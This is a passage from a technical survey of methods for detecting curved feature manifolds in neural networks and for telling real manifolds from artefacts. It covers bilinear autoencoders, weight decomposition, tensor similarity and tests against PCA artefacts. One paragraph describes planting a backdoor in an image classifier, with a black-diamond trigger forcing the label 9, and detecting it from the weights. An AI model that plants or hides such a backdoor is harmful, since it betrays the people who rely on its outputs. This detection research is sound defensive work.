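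The researchers acknowledge that they picked the most striking examples. For the 2025 paper, they spent about an hour inspecting roughly 50 candidates. Most concepts looked linear, although about half had some additional nonlinear structure. The 2026 paper also shows six latents chosen by their position in the list, after leaving out two active on too many tokens. Dooms and colleagues describe two as primarily linear and four as more cluster-like. This small sample supports the claim that many latents involve more than one direction, but not the claim that curves are common.

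### Stability across autoencoders

If two autoencoders trained on the same activations found different manifolds, it would be hard to know which to believe. Bilinear autoencoders allow an exact comparison from their weights. Let A be the linear map that takes xx^T to its reconstruction, and let A′ be the same map for a second autoencoder. Their similarity is

2 Tr(A^T A′) / (‖A‖² + ‖A′‖²),

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The similarity is 1 if the two autoencoders always give the same reconstruction. For two random sets of 8,192 perpendicular latents, it would be only about 1.6%.

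Dooms and Gauderis found over 99% similarity between autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Dooms and colleagues compared autoencoders with different sparsity penalties and found over 90% similarity when the penalties were close. When they matched individual latents as closely as possible, agreement was only 15 to 50%. Individual latents agreed even less across the three kinds of autoencoder, though overall similarity remained high.

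The formula in the 2026 paper replaces A with the matrix K, which contains only the overlaps among an autoencoder's own latents. With this formula, any two autoencoders with perpendicular latents of length one would have a similarity of 100%, even if they kept completely different products. This is probably a notation error, since the 2025 paper defines the measure with A.

Dooms and colleagues compare subspaces of the lifted space, which consists of products of coordinates, although they say that their autoencoders recover the same "input subspace". The stability of this subspace is expected given the connection with PCA. The training data largely determine which products are worth keeping, but many different sets of latents can keep them.

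Dooms and Gauderis argue that consistency of the whole matters more than consistency of the individual latents, because any mixture of bilinear latents is still a quadratic form that researchers can analyse. Dooms and colleagues add that the useful question may be which decomposition is easiest to interpret, not which is true. This is a reasonable defence of the autoencoder as a description of all the activations together, but a weaker defence of the named manifolds, because each comes from the eigenvectors of a single latent. If another run divides the same space differently, its latent for years may have different eigenvectors, or it may have no such latent.

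A more relevant test would be whether the three-dimensional subspace for years reappears in other runs. The viewer already calculates the overlap between the subspaces of different latents in one autoencoder, and researchers could do the same for latents from separate autoencoders.

These comparisons involve only the autoencoders' weights, not Qwen's own. Training the autoencoders on different text would be a harder test than changing the random seed or sparsity penalty.

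### The loss of sign

Like any quadratic form, a bilinear latent has the same value for an activation and its negative. Dooms and colleagues present this as an advantage when a direction and its opposite represent a single concept, because an SAE would need two latents to represent that concept.

Opposite directions can also represent different features, as in Elhage and colleagues' toy network, which stored four features as two opposite pairs. A rank-one latent would respond equally to both features in a pair. The same problem would affect the two features in the negation circuit, whose directions are almost exactly opposite.

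For a circle centred on the origin, the effect depends on how many values are equally spaced around it. Twelve months form six opposite pairs, so every latent restricted to that plane would have the same value for January and July. Seven weekdays form no opposite pairs, so the latents can still have different values for different days. But the point (cos 2t, sin 2t) goes around twice as the angle t goes around once, so the days appear in a different order, with Thursday and Friday next to Monday.

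As with an off-centre circle, a component m that is the same for all tokens can restore the sign that a quadratic form loses. If m is perpendicular to u, a latent that multiplies the activation's components along m and u is positive for m + u and negative for m − u. A latent could separate two meanings of "for" by sign in this way.

### The claimed exponential gain in selectivity

Dooms and colleagues also argue that squaring makes latents far more selective. Let x be a random point on the unit sphere in d dimensions and w a fixed unit vector. They prove that the ratio of the probability that (w · x)² exceeds a threshold τ to the probability that w · x exceeds τ shrinks exponentially with d. For τ = 0.5 and d = 1,024, they give a ratio of about 10⁻⁵⁶.

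The gain comes from the choice of thresholds. The condition (w · x)² > 0.5 requires w · x to be above 0.71 or below −0.71, while the linear latent only has to exceed 0.5. To compare them at the same distance from the origin, the squared latent needs the threshold τ². The condition (w · x)² > τ² then holds when w · x is above τ or below −τ. These two cases are equally likely on a sphere, so

P((w · x)² > τ²) / P(w · x > τ) = 2.

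With matched cut-offs, the rank-one latent is therefore active twice as often as the linear one in any number of dimensions. An SAE could get the supposed exponential gain, and a further factor of two, by raising its threshold from 0.5 to 0.71.

The figure of 10⁻⁵⁶ is also inaccurate because the proof treats w · x as Gaussian, which is a poor approximation so far from the centre. The exact distribution on the sphere gives roughly 10⁻⁹⁰, but this ratio still compares different cut-offs. Real activations are not spread evenly over a sphere either, so measured activations, such as those of the latent for possessive pronouns, are better evidence of selectivity than the theorem.

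### Causal evidence and rival methods

Neither paper tests whether the language model uses the subspaces. Dooms and colleagues name causal ablation as the most fruitful next step. Ablation is harder here than with an SAE, whose reconstruction can replace the original activation x in the model. A bilinear autoencoder outputs a matrix that usually doesn't equal x̂x̂^T for any vector x̂. The matrix's leading eigenvector would give an approximate direction, but not its sign. Researchers could avoid this problem by directly removing or changing the component of x in a latent's subspace.

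The geometry in the weights alone can't guarantee that steering stays on the manifold, because most of a latent's level set could be far from any real activation. Dooms and colleagues hope that it will provide this guarantee.

No independent study appears to have applied or criticised bilinear autoencoders. The May 2026 slides cite EVEE as an example of using such tools outside language models. Dooms worked on EVEE, which predicts the effects of genetic variants. Dooms and Gauderis write in *Bilinear Autoencoders*, a web page about the 2025 paper, that the work is in its "early days" and that much remains to be verified.

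Newer methods also learn whole subspaces but keep an input's position within each one. Fel and colleagues contrast their block-sparse featurizers with models of vision that combine the responses within a subspace into one number. In those models, a cell's response indicates that an edge is present but not exactly where it is. A composite latent with positive eigenvalues has the same limitation, whereas a block gives a full set of coordinates within its subspace.

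In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) give each latent a group of decoder directions and penalise the group's rank, so that simple features can use fewer dimensions. They tested the method on GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. Using the same kind of response to month names in Mistral-7B as the criterion, they selected 77 SAE latents but only eight groups. Within the most active group, the average positions of the twelve months formed a complete ring in calendar order. With matched budgets on GPT-2, the groups also showed less absorption, in which a specific latent takes over some cases from a more general one. However, the method had a higher reconstruction error.

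Learning subspaces does not ensure that each feature gets exactly one subspace. According to *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026), features still split across blocks, even in data with uncorrelated features. Mixing blocks of different sizes also failed, because features settled into blocks of the wrong size early in training. Composite latents vary in size too, and the pattern of units in each one becomes fixed before training ends. Dooms and colleagues did not test whether their features also settle into groups of the wrong size.

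## Extending weight-based detection to deep and ordinary models

Bilinear autoencoders describe a language model's activations, so studying how the model computes requires the model's own weights. The algebra of quadratic forms applies to a single bilinear layer, but a deployed model has dozens of layers, rescales its activations between them, and usually contains non-polynomial functions.

### From one layer to a deep model

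Each additional bilinear layer doubles the degree of the polynomial. Suppose a layer receives a point on a circle, (x, y) = (cos t, sin t), and computes (x² − y², 2xy). Its output is (cos 2t, sin 2t). A second layer with the same weights turns this into (cos 4t, sin 4t), which has degree four in the original coordinates. After L layers, the degree can reach 2^L.

Depth therefore lets a network build high-frequency functions of an angle from a plain circle, but it makes the layers harder to analyse together. With 1,000 inputs, a degree-two polynomial has about 500,000 coefficients, and a degree-four polynomial has about 42 billion. Higher-degree polynomials also generally have no equivalent of a symmetric matrix's perpendicular eigenvectors.

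Normalisation is another obstacle. A common method, RMSNorm, divides an activation by the root-mean-square of its entries, so x and 2x give the same result. No polynomial except a constant has this property. For a single quadratic form, the effect is mild. In d dimensions, the condition that the form equals c on the normalised activation becomes

x^T (Q − (c/d)I) x = 0,

where I is the identity matrix. Subtracting a multiple of I lowers every eigenvalue by the same amount and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. We can still read the same subspaces, although the level set is now a cone of rays from the origin. With several layers, each division depends on the input in a different way, and the result is no longer a polynomial.

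The remaining obstacles are the nonlinear function in the gate of most current MLPs and the softmax in attention, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to one.

### Transformers built from polynomials

Researchers can avoid these functions by training a transformer that has bilinear layers instead of MLPs and a different form of attention. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) describes an attention layer that computes two sets of scores and multiplies them entry by entry, without a softmax. Each score multiplies the current token's activation by an earlier token's, so the product of two scores has degree four. Multiplying by the information that the head copies raises the degree to five, and two such layers can reach degree 25.

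Performance seems to drop only slightly, though the evidence is limited. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that transformers with bilinear MLPs are 6% less sample-efficient, a gap that longer training can offset when data are plentiful. Only informal experiments have replaced the softmax as well. At about 500 million parameters, the polynomial version needed roughly 4% more training data to reach the same loss, but it also had about 10% more parameters and still normalised its queries and keys. The gap was much larger for smaller models.

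These experiments measured performance and did not look for curved features.

### Converting a pretrained model

Fine-tuning an existing model could avoid the expense of training a new one. Many open models use the function v · sigmoid(βv) in the gate, with β = 1. At β = 0 the sigmoid is always ½, so the gate becomes linear and the layer becomes bilinear. In their 2024 paper on weight-based decomposition, Pearce and colleagues converted the 22-layer TinyLlama-1.1B on a single graphics card. The loss was the same whether they set β to 0 immediately or lowered it gradually.

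| Model | Fine-tuning tokens | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.559 |
| Bilinear | 105 million | 2.450 |
| Bilinear | 500 million | 2.354 |
| Original design, fine-tuned | 105 million | 2.294 |

After 500 million tokens, the bilinear model's loss was 0.06 higher than the fine-tuned original's and was still falling. This gap is small given that the conversion used less than 0.02% as many tokens as the original training. The bilinear versions have a lower loss than the original without fine-tuning, but that comparison favors them because the validation text came from a different collection than TinyLlama's training data, and fine-tuning adapted them to it.

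The conversion would allow eigenvector analysis of TinyLlama's MLPs, though it leaves the softmax and normalisation in place. Pearce and colleagues did not carry out that analysis, and they warn that the conversion may alter the model's knowledge and circuits unpredictably. A circle in the converted weights would therefore not establish that the original model uses one. Researchers would need to check whether both models place the same values, such as the months, in the same plane.

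### Decomposing several layers together

The single-layer method is simple to extend to deeper networks, but the extension takes a lot of computation. We find the eigenvectors for an output of the last layer, treat each as an output direction of the layer below, and repeat. With d dimensions and L layers, this produces d^L eigenvectors at the bottom for each output, or 90,000 for a two-layer model with 300 dimensions.

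Most of the eigenvalues may not matter. In a two-layer digit classifier, Pearce and colleagues found that each digit typically had one prominent positive and one prominent negative eigenvalue in the second layer. For the digit 6, the positive part responded to sharp lines specific to a 6, and the negative part responded to vague 6-like shapes. They suggest that this helps the model reject other digits that resemble a 6.

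To avoid the exponential growth, Dooms and colleagues use χ-nets, which are stacks of bilinear layers, and an algorithm that simplifies the whole stack. The algorithm first rewrites each layer so that its components are perpendicular, passing the remaining factor up to the next layer. It then ranks the directions at each connection between layers by how much they contribute to the polynomial that the whole network computes, and removes those that contribute least. A constant input lets the network use lower-degree terms as well as those of the highest degree.

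A three-layer χ-net reached about 85% accuracy on photographs of house numbers, compared with 87% for a ReLU network. Removing about 70% of the dimensions did not reduce accuracy. By one measure of effective dimension, the connections used between 2 and 13 dimensions, whereas decomposing each layer separately suggested 83 to 229. Analyzing layers one at a time can therefore overestimate how many dimensions the network uses.

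The result provides little evidence about manifolds. Interactions with the constant input made up about 90% of the first two layers' weights by size, so these layers were nearly linear. The last layer's leading eigenvectors, traced back to the pixels, looked like typical digits. If a deeper network treated all angles on a circle alike, the circle's plane would probably appear as two equally important directions. The method returns only perpendicular directions, so it can't separate more features than there are dimensions.

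### Comparing networks from their weights

Tensor similarity is a version of cosine similarity for polynomial networks. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues define it from the average inner product of two networks' outputs over random Gaussian inputs. It equals 1 only if one network's output is always the same positive multiple of the other's. A layer-by-layer calculation gives the average inner product exactly from the weights, without sampling inputs or writing out the full polynomial.

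For example, suppose one neuron computes (x + y)(x − y) and another computes (x − y)(x + y). Listed in order, their weights are (1, 1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, 1). The cosine similarity of these lists is 0, but the neurons compute the same function, so their tensor similarity is 1.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used the measure to detect a backdoor. They trained an image classifier to label any picture with a small black diamond as a 9. The attack worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images remained at 81%. They then measured how far similarity dropped between checkpoints from before and after the change, relative to checkpoints from the same period.

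| Measure | Drop in similarity |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Stored weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the output "9" | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Outputs on altered images gave the clearest signal, but using them requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity gave a moderate signal without that knowledge. In a two-layer transformer with bilinear attention and no MLPs, it also showed sharp transitions during training that other measures blurred. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that they detected changes more thoroughly than they identified the components responsible.

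The experiment most relevant to manifolds used a single bilinear layer trained on modular addition. Tensor similarity showed that the network's function kept changing after validation accuracy became perfect. A separate Fourier analysis of the embeddings, rather than the similarity scores, revealed that the network was still settling on its frequencies, each of which corresponds to a circle.

Tensor similarity could also test for the rotational symmetry that a circular feature might produce. In the layer that computes cos(a + b) from two circles, rotating the first circle by θ in the weights changes the output to cos(a + b + θ), whose similarity to the original is cos θ. Also rotating the second circle by −θ restores the similarity to 1. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues did not try this test, which would need candidate planes to rotate.

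A low score is also hard to interpret, because random Gaussian inputs rarely fall on a particular curve. For instance, x² + y² and 1 are equal everywhere on the unit circle, but their tensor similarity is only 0.71. Two networks could therefore process a circular feature identically and still appear different.

### Attention scores

Every standard transformer already contains a bilinear operation. Before the softmax, an attention head gives a pair of tokens the score

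x^T W_Q^T W_K y,

where x is the current token's activation, y is an earlier token's, and W_Q and W_K are the query and key weights. The matrix M = W_Q^T W_K determines which properties of the two tokens the head matches. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to token position, which gives a different M for each distance between the tokens.

Since x and y are different vectors, the antisymmetric part of M matters, unlike in a bilinear layer. The appropriate decomposition is the singular value decomposition, which writes the score as

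σ₁(u₁ · x)(v₁ · y) + σ₂(u₂ · x)(v₂ · y) + …

Each term matches a direction u in the current token with a direction v in the earlier one, and the singular value σ gives the strength of the match. The number of terms can't exceed the head's dimension. In the model studied in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, for example, activations have 768 dimensions but each head has at most 128 terms.

Suppose the tokens have positions a and b on two circles, and the head gives the score cos(a + 30° − b). Gurnee and colleagues found this kind of comparison in the line-breaking model. In the coordinates of the circles, M has rows (0.87, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.87), and both singular values are 1. Keeping only the symmetric part would leave 0.87 cos(a − b) and lose the 30-degree offset.

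Equal singular values suggest that the head compares angles, but, like equal eigenvalues, they could also come from two unrelated features. The decomposition doesn't reveal the offset either, because the zero point on each circle is arbitrary. Gurnee and colleagues needed activations to fix those zero points.

Researchers can also fit a bilinear form to an ordinary model's activations. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) does this for a transformer trained on Othello moves. Standard probes need 192 directions, one for each combination of a square and its state. The paper's probe instead learns one vector for each of the 64 squares, one vector for each of the three states, and a map that turns the activation into a matrix linking the square vectors to the state vectors.

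This probe also reached 99% accuracy, and using it to edit the model's representation of the board changed the predicted moves as expected. The square vectors formed a saddle-shaped surface that reflected the board's rows and columns. Researchers can see this manifold in weights without running any inputs, but those weights belong to the probe rather than to the model. The result still shows that a set of linear directions can have a geometric order that separate probes don't reveal.

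### Splitting the model's weights into components

Parameter decomposition works on ordinary models without changing their architecture. It represents a network's weights as a sum of simple components, only a few of which matter for any given input. The first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (2025), estimated each component's effect and kept a preset number of components for each input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced this with causal importance, which measures how much of a component one can remove for a given input without changing the output.

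*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* extends this approach to a small language model. The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents, UV^T. The vector V determines what a subcomponent reads from the activation, and U determines what it writes. A second network predicts each subcomponent's importance, from 0 to 1, for each token. Training then weakens the subcomponents predicted to be unimportant, either by random amounts or by amounts chosen to do the most damage, and penalises any change in the output.

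Goodfire's researchers applied this method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 mattered for each token. Keeping only those that mattered raised the loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, which the model had reached after about a tenth of its training. A longer search for damaging removals could also break the decomposition, so it is only partly faithful to the model.

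#### How a circle would appear

A matrix that rotates a circle by 30 degrees has rank two, so it needs at least two rank-one subcomponents. One could read the horizontal and the other the vertical coordinate, but any other pair of perpendicular axes would work too. Both coordinates are nonzero at most points on the circle, so the model would usually need both subcomponents. The circle's plane would appear as two subcomponents that matter for nearly the same tokens, and researchers would have to group them to recognise the plane.

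Unlike an SAE, this method is unlikely to divide a flat circle into short arcs. The subcomponents must add up to the original matrix, so if ten of them read along evenly spaced axes, each can supply only a fifth of the rotation along its own axis, and nearly all ten would be needed at every point. The method can give each value its own subcomponent only when the curve spans about as many dimensions as it has values, as a rippled curve through the seven weekdays might.

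Addition makes the grouping more complicated. *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (2026) analyses modular addition in networks with real-valued weights and finds that most frequencies form a two-dimensional block containing four perpendicular rank-one terms. These correspond to the four products in

cos(a + b − c) = cos a cos b cos c − sin a sin b cos c + sin a cos b sin c + cos a sin b sin c,

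where c is the angle of a candidate answer. With complex numbers, each frequency needs only a single product. A method that insists on rank-one pieces would thus divide one operation on a circle into several parts.

No parameter decomposition appears to have recovered a circular feature from a language model, though *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* notes that such methods can identify known multidimensional mechanisms in toy models. The paper also develops a way to group subcomponents, but rarely uses it because most were interpretable individually. Some subcomponents, however, seemed to perform two unrelated computations, depending on whether the activation pointed along V or against it. One axis of a circle of months could look similar, with January at one end and July at the other, so inspecting subcomponents one at a time might miss a circle.

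#### Attention and activation data

The method also describes attention in terms of pairs of query and key subcomponents. Each pair contributes a single product to the attention score, like one term of a singular value decomposition, but different pairs need not be perpendicular. In the 67-million-parameter model, one query subcomponent responds to certain forms of "to be". Together with a particular key subcomponent, it detects these verbs after "it". A second key subcomponent plays a mostly overlapping role. Attention subcomponents typically span several heads, so analysing each head separately would split some of these interactions. The interactions are low-rank and link features at two token positions, but they involve grammatical categories rather than points on a curve.

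*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) argues that weights alone can't determine the right decomposition, because many sets of components add up to the same matrix. Its method learns a sparse dictionary of activations alongside the weight components, and each dictionary entry switches one rank-one component on or off. It trains the components to reproduce the matrix's output, which is easier in a large model than measuring their effect on the model's final output.

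Cao and colleagues tested single matrices from three models, the largest with about eight billion parameters. On Gemma-2-2B, an AI judge saw four inputs that activated a component and one that didn't, and it picked out the odd one 62% of the time. For Goodfire's method, accuracy was 20%, the same as guessing. However, the new method may handle curved features less well. It drops the requirement that components add up to the original matrix, which was the main reason not to tile a circle. Its sparse dictionary could therefore divide the circle into arcs, as an SAE does.

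### Interference between weights

Even if we knew a model's features perfectly, some of the weights connecting them would be accidents of superposition. For example, a model might store three features in two dimensions as unit vectors 120° apart. If one component writes the first feature and a later component reads the second, the connection between them has strength (1, 0) · (−0.5, 0.866) = −0.5, even if the two features are unrelated. A connection calculated by multiplying the weights along a path is called a virtual weight.

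Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured how often such connections are useful. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and calculated the roughly 331 million virtual weights among its tokens, positions, learned features and outputs. All of these weights depend on activations with only 256 dimensions.

In one example, the model has to complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the output raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make the predictions worse. The weight persists because other paths lower the score of "utions" enough that it rarely matters.

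Turner and colleagues define a weight's effectiveness as how much it changes the model's predictions on real text, and its helpfulness as whether it lowers the loss. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the loss much more at every level of pruning.

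Some large weights are informative. For example, the largest weights of a feature that responds to Chinese text predicted parts of Chinese characters. Filtering still left many weights to explain, since nearly half of a random sample were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues conclude that a better set of features would help more than a better filter.

Interference makes manifolds harder to find because eigenvalues and singular values measure the size of weights, not their use. The interaction between two features contributes to an interaction matrix even if no text ever activates both. A plane with two large, nearly equal eigenvalues may therefore have little effect on the model's output for real inputs, while a circle that the model relies on may have much smaller eigenvalues.

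Reading one path in isolation can also be misleading. One feature for line breaks depends on the current token and on whether the preceding text looks like code, but its largest positive input weights come from token positions, which this model encodes with sines and cosines. Someone looking for curves in those weights alone might conclude that the feature follows a wave over position. However, position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant total.

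An orderly pattern across many values is less likely to be interference than a single large weight is. Superposition can easily produce one accidental connection, but it is unlikely to shift 150 character counts by nearly the same amount, as the boundary heads in the line-breaking model do.

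## Telling a real manifold from an artefact

A smooth curve in a plot of activations may be an artefact. Common plotting methods turn many kinds of data into curves, and a few points can fall into the right order by chance. Researchers who propose a manifold therefore have to show that the shape is in the activations themselves before they ask whether the model uses it.

### Curves that PCA produces

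A random walk in a space of several thousand dimensions is a long series of steps, each in a random direction. The steps are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the path doesn't follow any simple curve, but a plot of its first two principal components is a parabola. If t runs from 0 at the start of the walk to 1 at its end, the first component is proportional to cos(πt) and the second to cos(2πt). Since cos(2πt) = 2cos²(πt) − 1, the second is a quadratic function of the first.

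PCA can bend a simple sequence of points into a curve known as a horseshoe. PCA depends only on the distances between points, and when those distances depend only on how far apart the points are in the sequence, the components are approximately waves along it, with the slowest first. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) analyses a horseshoe in the votes of the 2005 US House of Representatives, and describes others in ecological data that follow a single gradient, such as altitude. The order of the points along such a horseshoe is real, but the bend doesn't represent a second property.

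Some methods can also hide a real dimension. Given a long, thin strip, which has two intrinsic dimensions, they return a second coordinate that only repeats the first at twice the frequency, so the plot shows a parabola and loses the strip's width. *Manifold learning* (2023) therefore treats a horseshoe as a possible sign that a dimension of the data has collapsed. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on related work in neuroscience, explains that such methods optimise particular statistical properties of the data, which need not agree with the most intuitive explanation.

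Finding that a few components capture most of the variance is also weak evidence of a manifold. The first six components of a long random walk account for about 91% of its variance. In the line-breaking model, six components captured 95% of the variance between the average activations for different character counts, which alone barely distinguishes those averages from a random walk.

### What the standard checks rule out

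Seven points can appear around a circle in 360 different orders, if we ignore the starting point and the direction of travel. A random arrangement of the weekdays therefore has a 1 in 360 chance of matching the calendar. If researchers inspect ten planes in each of 30 layers, and the 300 plots are independent, the chance that at least one shows the right order is 57%. Neighbouring layers are similar, which lowers this figure, but searching many plots still makes a chance match more likely. Twelve months have about 20 million possible orders, so a correct order is much less likely to occur by chance.

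Shuffling the labels and repeating the analysis measures how often chance produces an equally good order. Researchers should repeat the whole search for each shuffle, including the choice of layer and plane. Shuffling doesn't expose a horseshoe artefact, because the order of the points along the curve is genuine. It also can't give a p-value below about 0.003 for the cyclic order of the seven days of the week.

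A smooth closed curve can pass through any seven points in any order, so fitting the points well is not evidence of a manifold. Predicting a value that was left out of the fit is a better test. *The Shape of Beliefs* reports that one can interpolate the probe for a mean of 350 from the probes for 300 and 400. Interpolation would not work for unrelated categories such as cats, dogs and horses. This result is about the probes, and the paper stresses that the geometry for reading a value can differ from that of the activations that encode it.

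A test that leaves out a named weekday can fail even when the manifold is real. On the three-frequency curve described earlier, all seven days are equally far apart, so researchers can't use the other six to predict where the missing day belongs on the curve. To test such a curve, they would need phrases for times between the named days.

An untrained network with random weights is another useful control, because it shows what the architecture and inputs produce without learning. Even a random network may turn character counts into a smooth path, since a count changes gradually along a line of text, so this control is a strict test for them. It gives the seven weekday names unrelated vectors, so word embeddings are a stricter test for weekdays. They reflect which words occur together but don't calculate anything with them.

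#### Estimating dimension

Most estimates of intrinsic dimension come from counting the neighbours within a given distance of each point. When the distance doubles, the count roughly doubles on a curve and quadruples on a surface. This difference can reveal that an apparent curve is really a strip or a filled disc.

In high dimension, noise that is small in each coordinate can be large in total. Suppose the activations lie on a circle of radius 1, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.05 in each of 1,000 dimensions. The total length of the noise is about 0.05 × √1,000 = 1.58, which is more than the radius, so the nearest neighbours reflect the noise instead of the circle. The number of points needed also grows exponentially with the dimension, and seven points are too few for any useful estimate.

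Averaging the activations for each value of a variable reduces the noise, but it also biases the result toward a curve. If a researcher averages by character count, the averages can vary only with the count. Even a cloud with many dimensions will then give a single sequence of points, which may look like a curve.

#### Looking for holes

Persistent homology tests for loops. It gradually increases a distance threshold, connecting every pair of points closer than the threshold and filling in each triangle whose corners are all connected. A loop that appears at a small threshold and isn't filled in until a much larger one is likely to be a real hole in the data. With enough points, the method can distinguish a circle from a horseshoe.

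The next table applies it to seven weekdays on the curves with one, two and three frequencies, with all vectors scaled to length one.

| Frequencies | Loop through the days appears | Loop fills |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.87 | 1.95 |
| Two | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Three | Never | – |

All three curves are closed loops, but the test clearly detects the hole only in the first. With three frequencies, every pair of days connects at the same distance, so the loop fills as soon as it appears.

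Noise has a similar effect because it adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. With the noise from the previous example, the one-frequency loop appears at a distance of about 2.40 and fills at about 2.97, so the ratio between the two falls from 2.2 to 1.2. Finding a hole also doesn't show what caused it. For example, the ring that appears when a plot keeps only the strongest activations would pass this test.

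### Different dictionaries from the same data

These checks assume that researchers have already chosen what to examine. If they start from an SAE's dictionary entries, that choice partly depends on the SAE's random initialisation.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same text in the same order and changed only their random starting weights. They then matched the entries of each pair of SAEs one to one, and counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 33,000 entries each, trained on a layer of the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their entries. SAEs with 131,000 entries each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

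Training more SAEs helped only slowly. With nine, about 35% of the entries in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these were hard to explain, but some were clear, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single SAE therefore misses some interpretable features and learns some arbitrary ones.

The overlap was higher with smaller dictionaries, longer training, and ReLU rather than TopK SAEs. This may help explain why Peng and colleagues found that about 70% of the directions in their smallest dictionaries persisted in larger ones. They also studied different models and used a different test of persistence, so the two results don't directly conflict.

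Paulo and Belrose suggest that SAEs with different starting weights may divide up a nonlinear feature differently. A flat circle is unlikely to explain many of the mismatches. Suppose two SAEs each cover it with ten evenly spaced directions, and each direction in one set lies halfway between two neighbours in the other. The nearest directions are then 18° apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.95, well above the threshold for counting as shared. On a curve with three equally strong frequencies, the same offset gives 0.78, which is still above the threshold. Only curves with higher frequencies, or with fewer directions covering them, would produce mismatches this way.

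Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a large enough SAE would find one correct list of features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. To test completeness, they inserted dictionary entries from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some entries improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAEs had missed information. Others mostly duplicated what the smaller SAE represented.

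"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether SAE entries are atomic by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. An entry for "Einstein" split into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The paper argues that the sparsity penalty would favour such combined entries. A network that represents three colours and three shapes needs six directions, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine directions, one for each combination, so that only one has to be active.

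For a manifold, this means a large SAE might learn entries for "Monday in a news report" and "Monday in a diary" instead of one entry for each weekday. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

It is better to compare subspaces between runs than single directions, because two dictionaries may divide a plane differently and still span it. Similarly, the reconstructions of bilinear autoencoders match more closely than their individual latents do. If the weekdays lie in nearly the same subspace in ten runs, that subspace is probably not an artefact of the random starting weights.

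### Maps that can fit anything

Replacing directions with curved maps creates another problem, because sufficiently flexible maps can align almost any network with almost any algorithm, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

Their result concerns causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. An alignment map translates the network's activations into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold one of the algorithm's variables. Researchers copy the values of those coordinates from one input to another and check whether the output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same swap. Distributed alignment search, which Feucht and colleagues applied to the months of the year, uses a linear alignment map.

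The theorem allows any reversible map. It assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs have different activations at every layer, and that at each layer, every output can be produced by some activation. The network must also solve the task, and its layers must be able to accommodate the order of the algorithm's steps. Under these conditions, a map can rearrange the activations so that every swap produces an activation that gives the required answer, which means the map creates the match with the algorithm that researchers attribute to the network.

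Sutter and colleagues also showed that training can find such maps in practice. Their language task used sentences in which one person gives something to another, and the model had to predict the recipient's name. The algorithm's variable recorded the order of the two names. A nonlinear map aligned the algorithm perfectly with models that had random weights and could not do the task. Linear maps approached perfect alignment only when the model was fully trained, and their alignment improved roughly in step with the model's performance.

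The maps generalised to new examples made from familiar names, but the nonlinear map failed on names that were not in its training data. Testing on new values can therefore expose at least some empty alignments.

Methods that search for manifolds with curved maps can also produce artefacts. Given any seven distinct activations, one for each day of the week, a closed curve can pass through them in calendar order, and a flexible map can deform that curve into a perfect circle. If researchers adjust the map until swaps around the circle work, their success is weak evidence about the original network. They need to restrict the map before testing it on new values and on an untrained network.

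Quadratic forms are less flexible than the maps in the theorem, so the proof doesn't show that they too can fit anything. A plane computed from model weights has the further advantage that researchers cannot have fitted it to the outcome if they chose it before running any interventions.

### Steering along a fitted curve

The most direct test of whether a model uses a curve is to move an activation along it and observe the output. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?"

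They took activations from layer 28, reduced them to 64 dimensions with PCA, averaged them for each correct answer, and fitted a cubic spline to the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's normal outputs, represented as a probability for each day and one for all other tokens combined. Before the second fit, they took the square root of each probability so that ordinary distance would give a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

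To steer from one day to another in a straight line, they mixed the two average activations, h₀ and h₁:

h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁.

To steer along the curve, they mixed the positions u₀ and u₁ instead, and used the function s that turns a position into a point on the curve:

h(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁).

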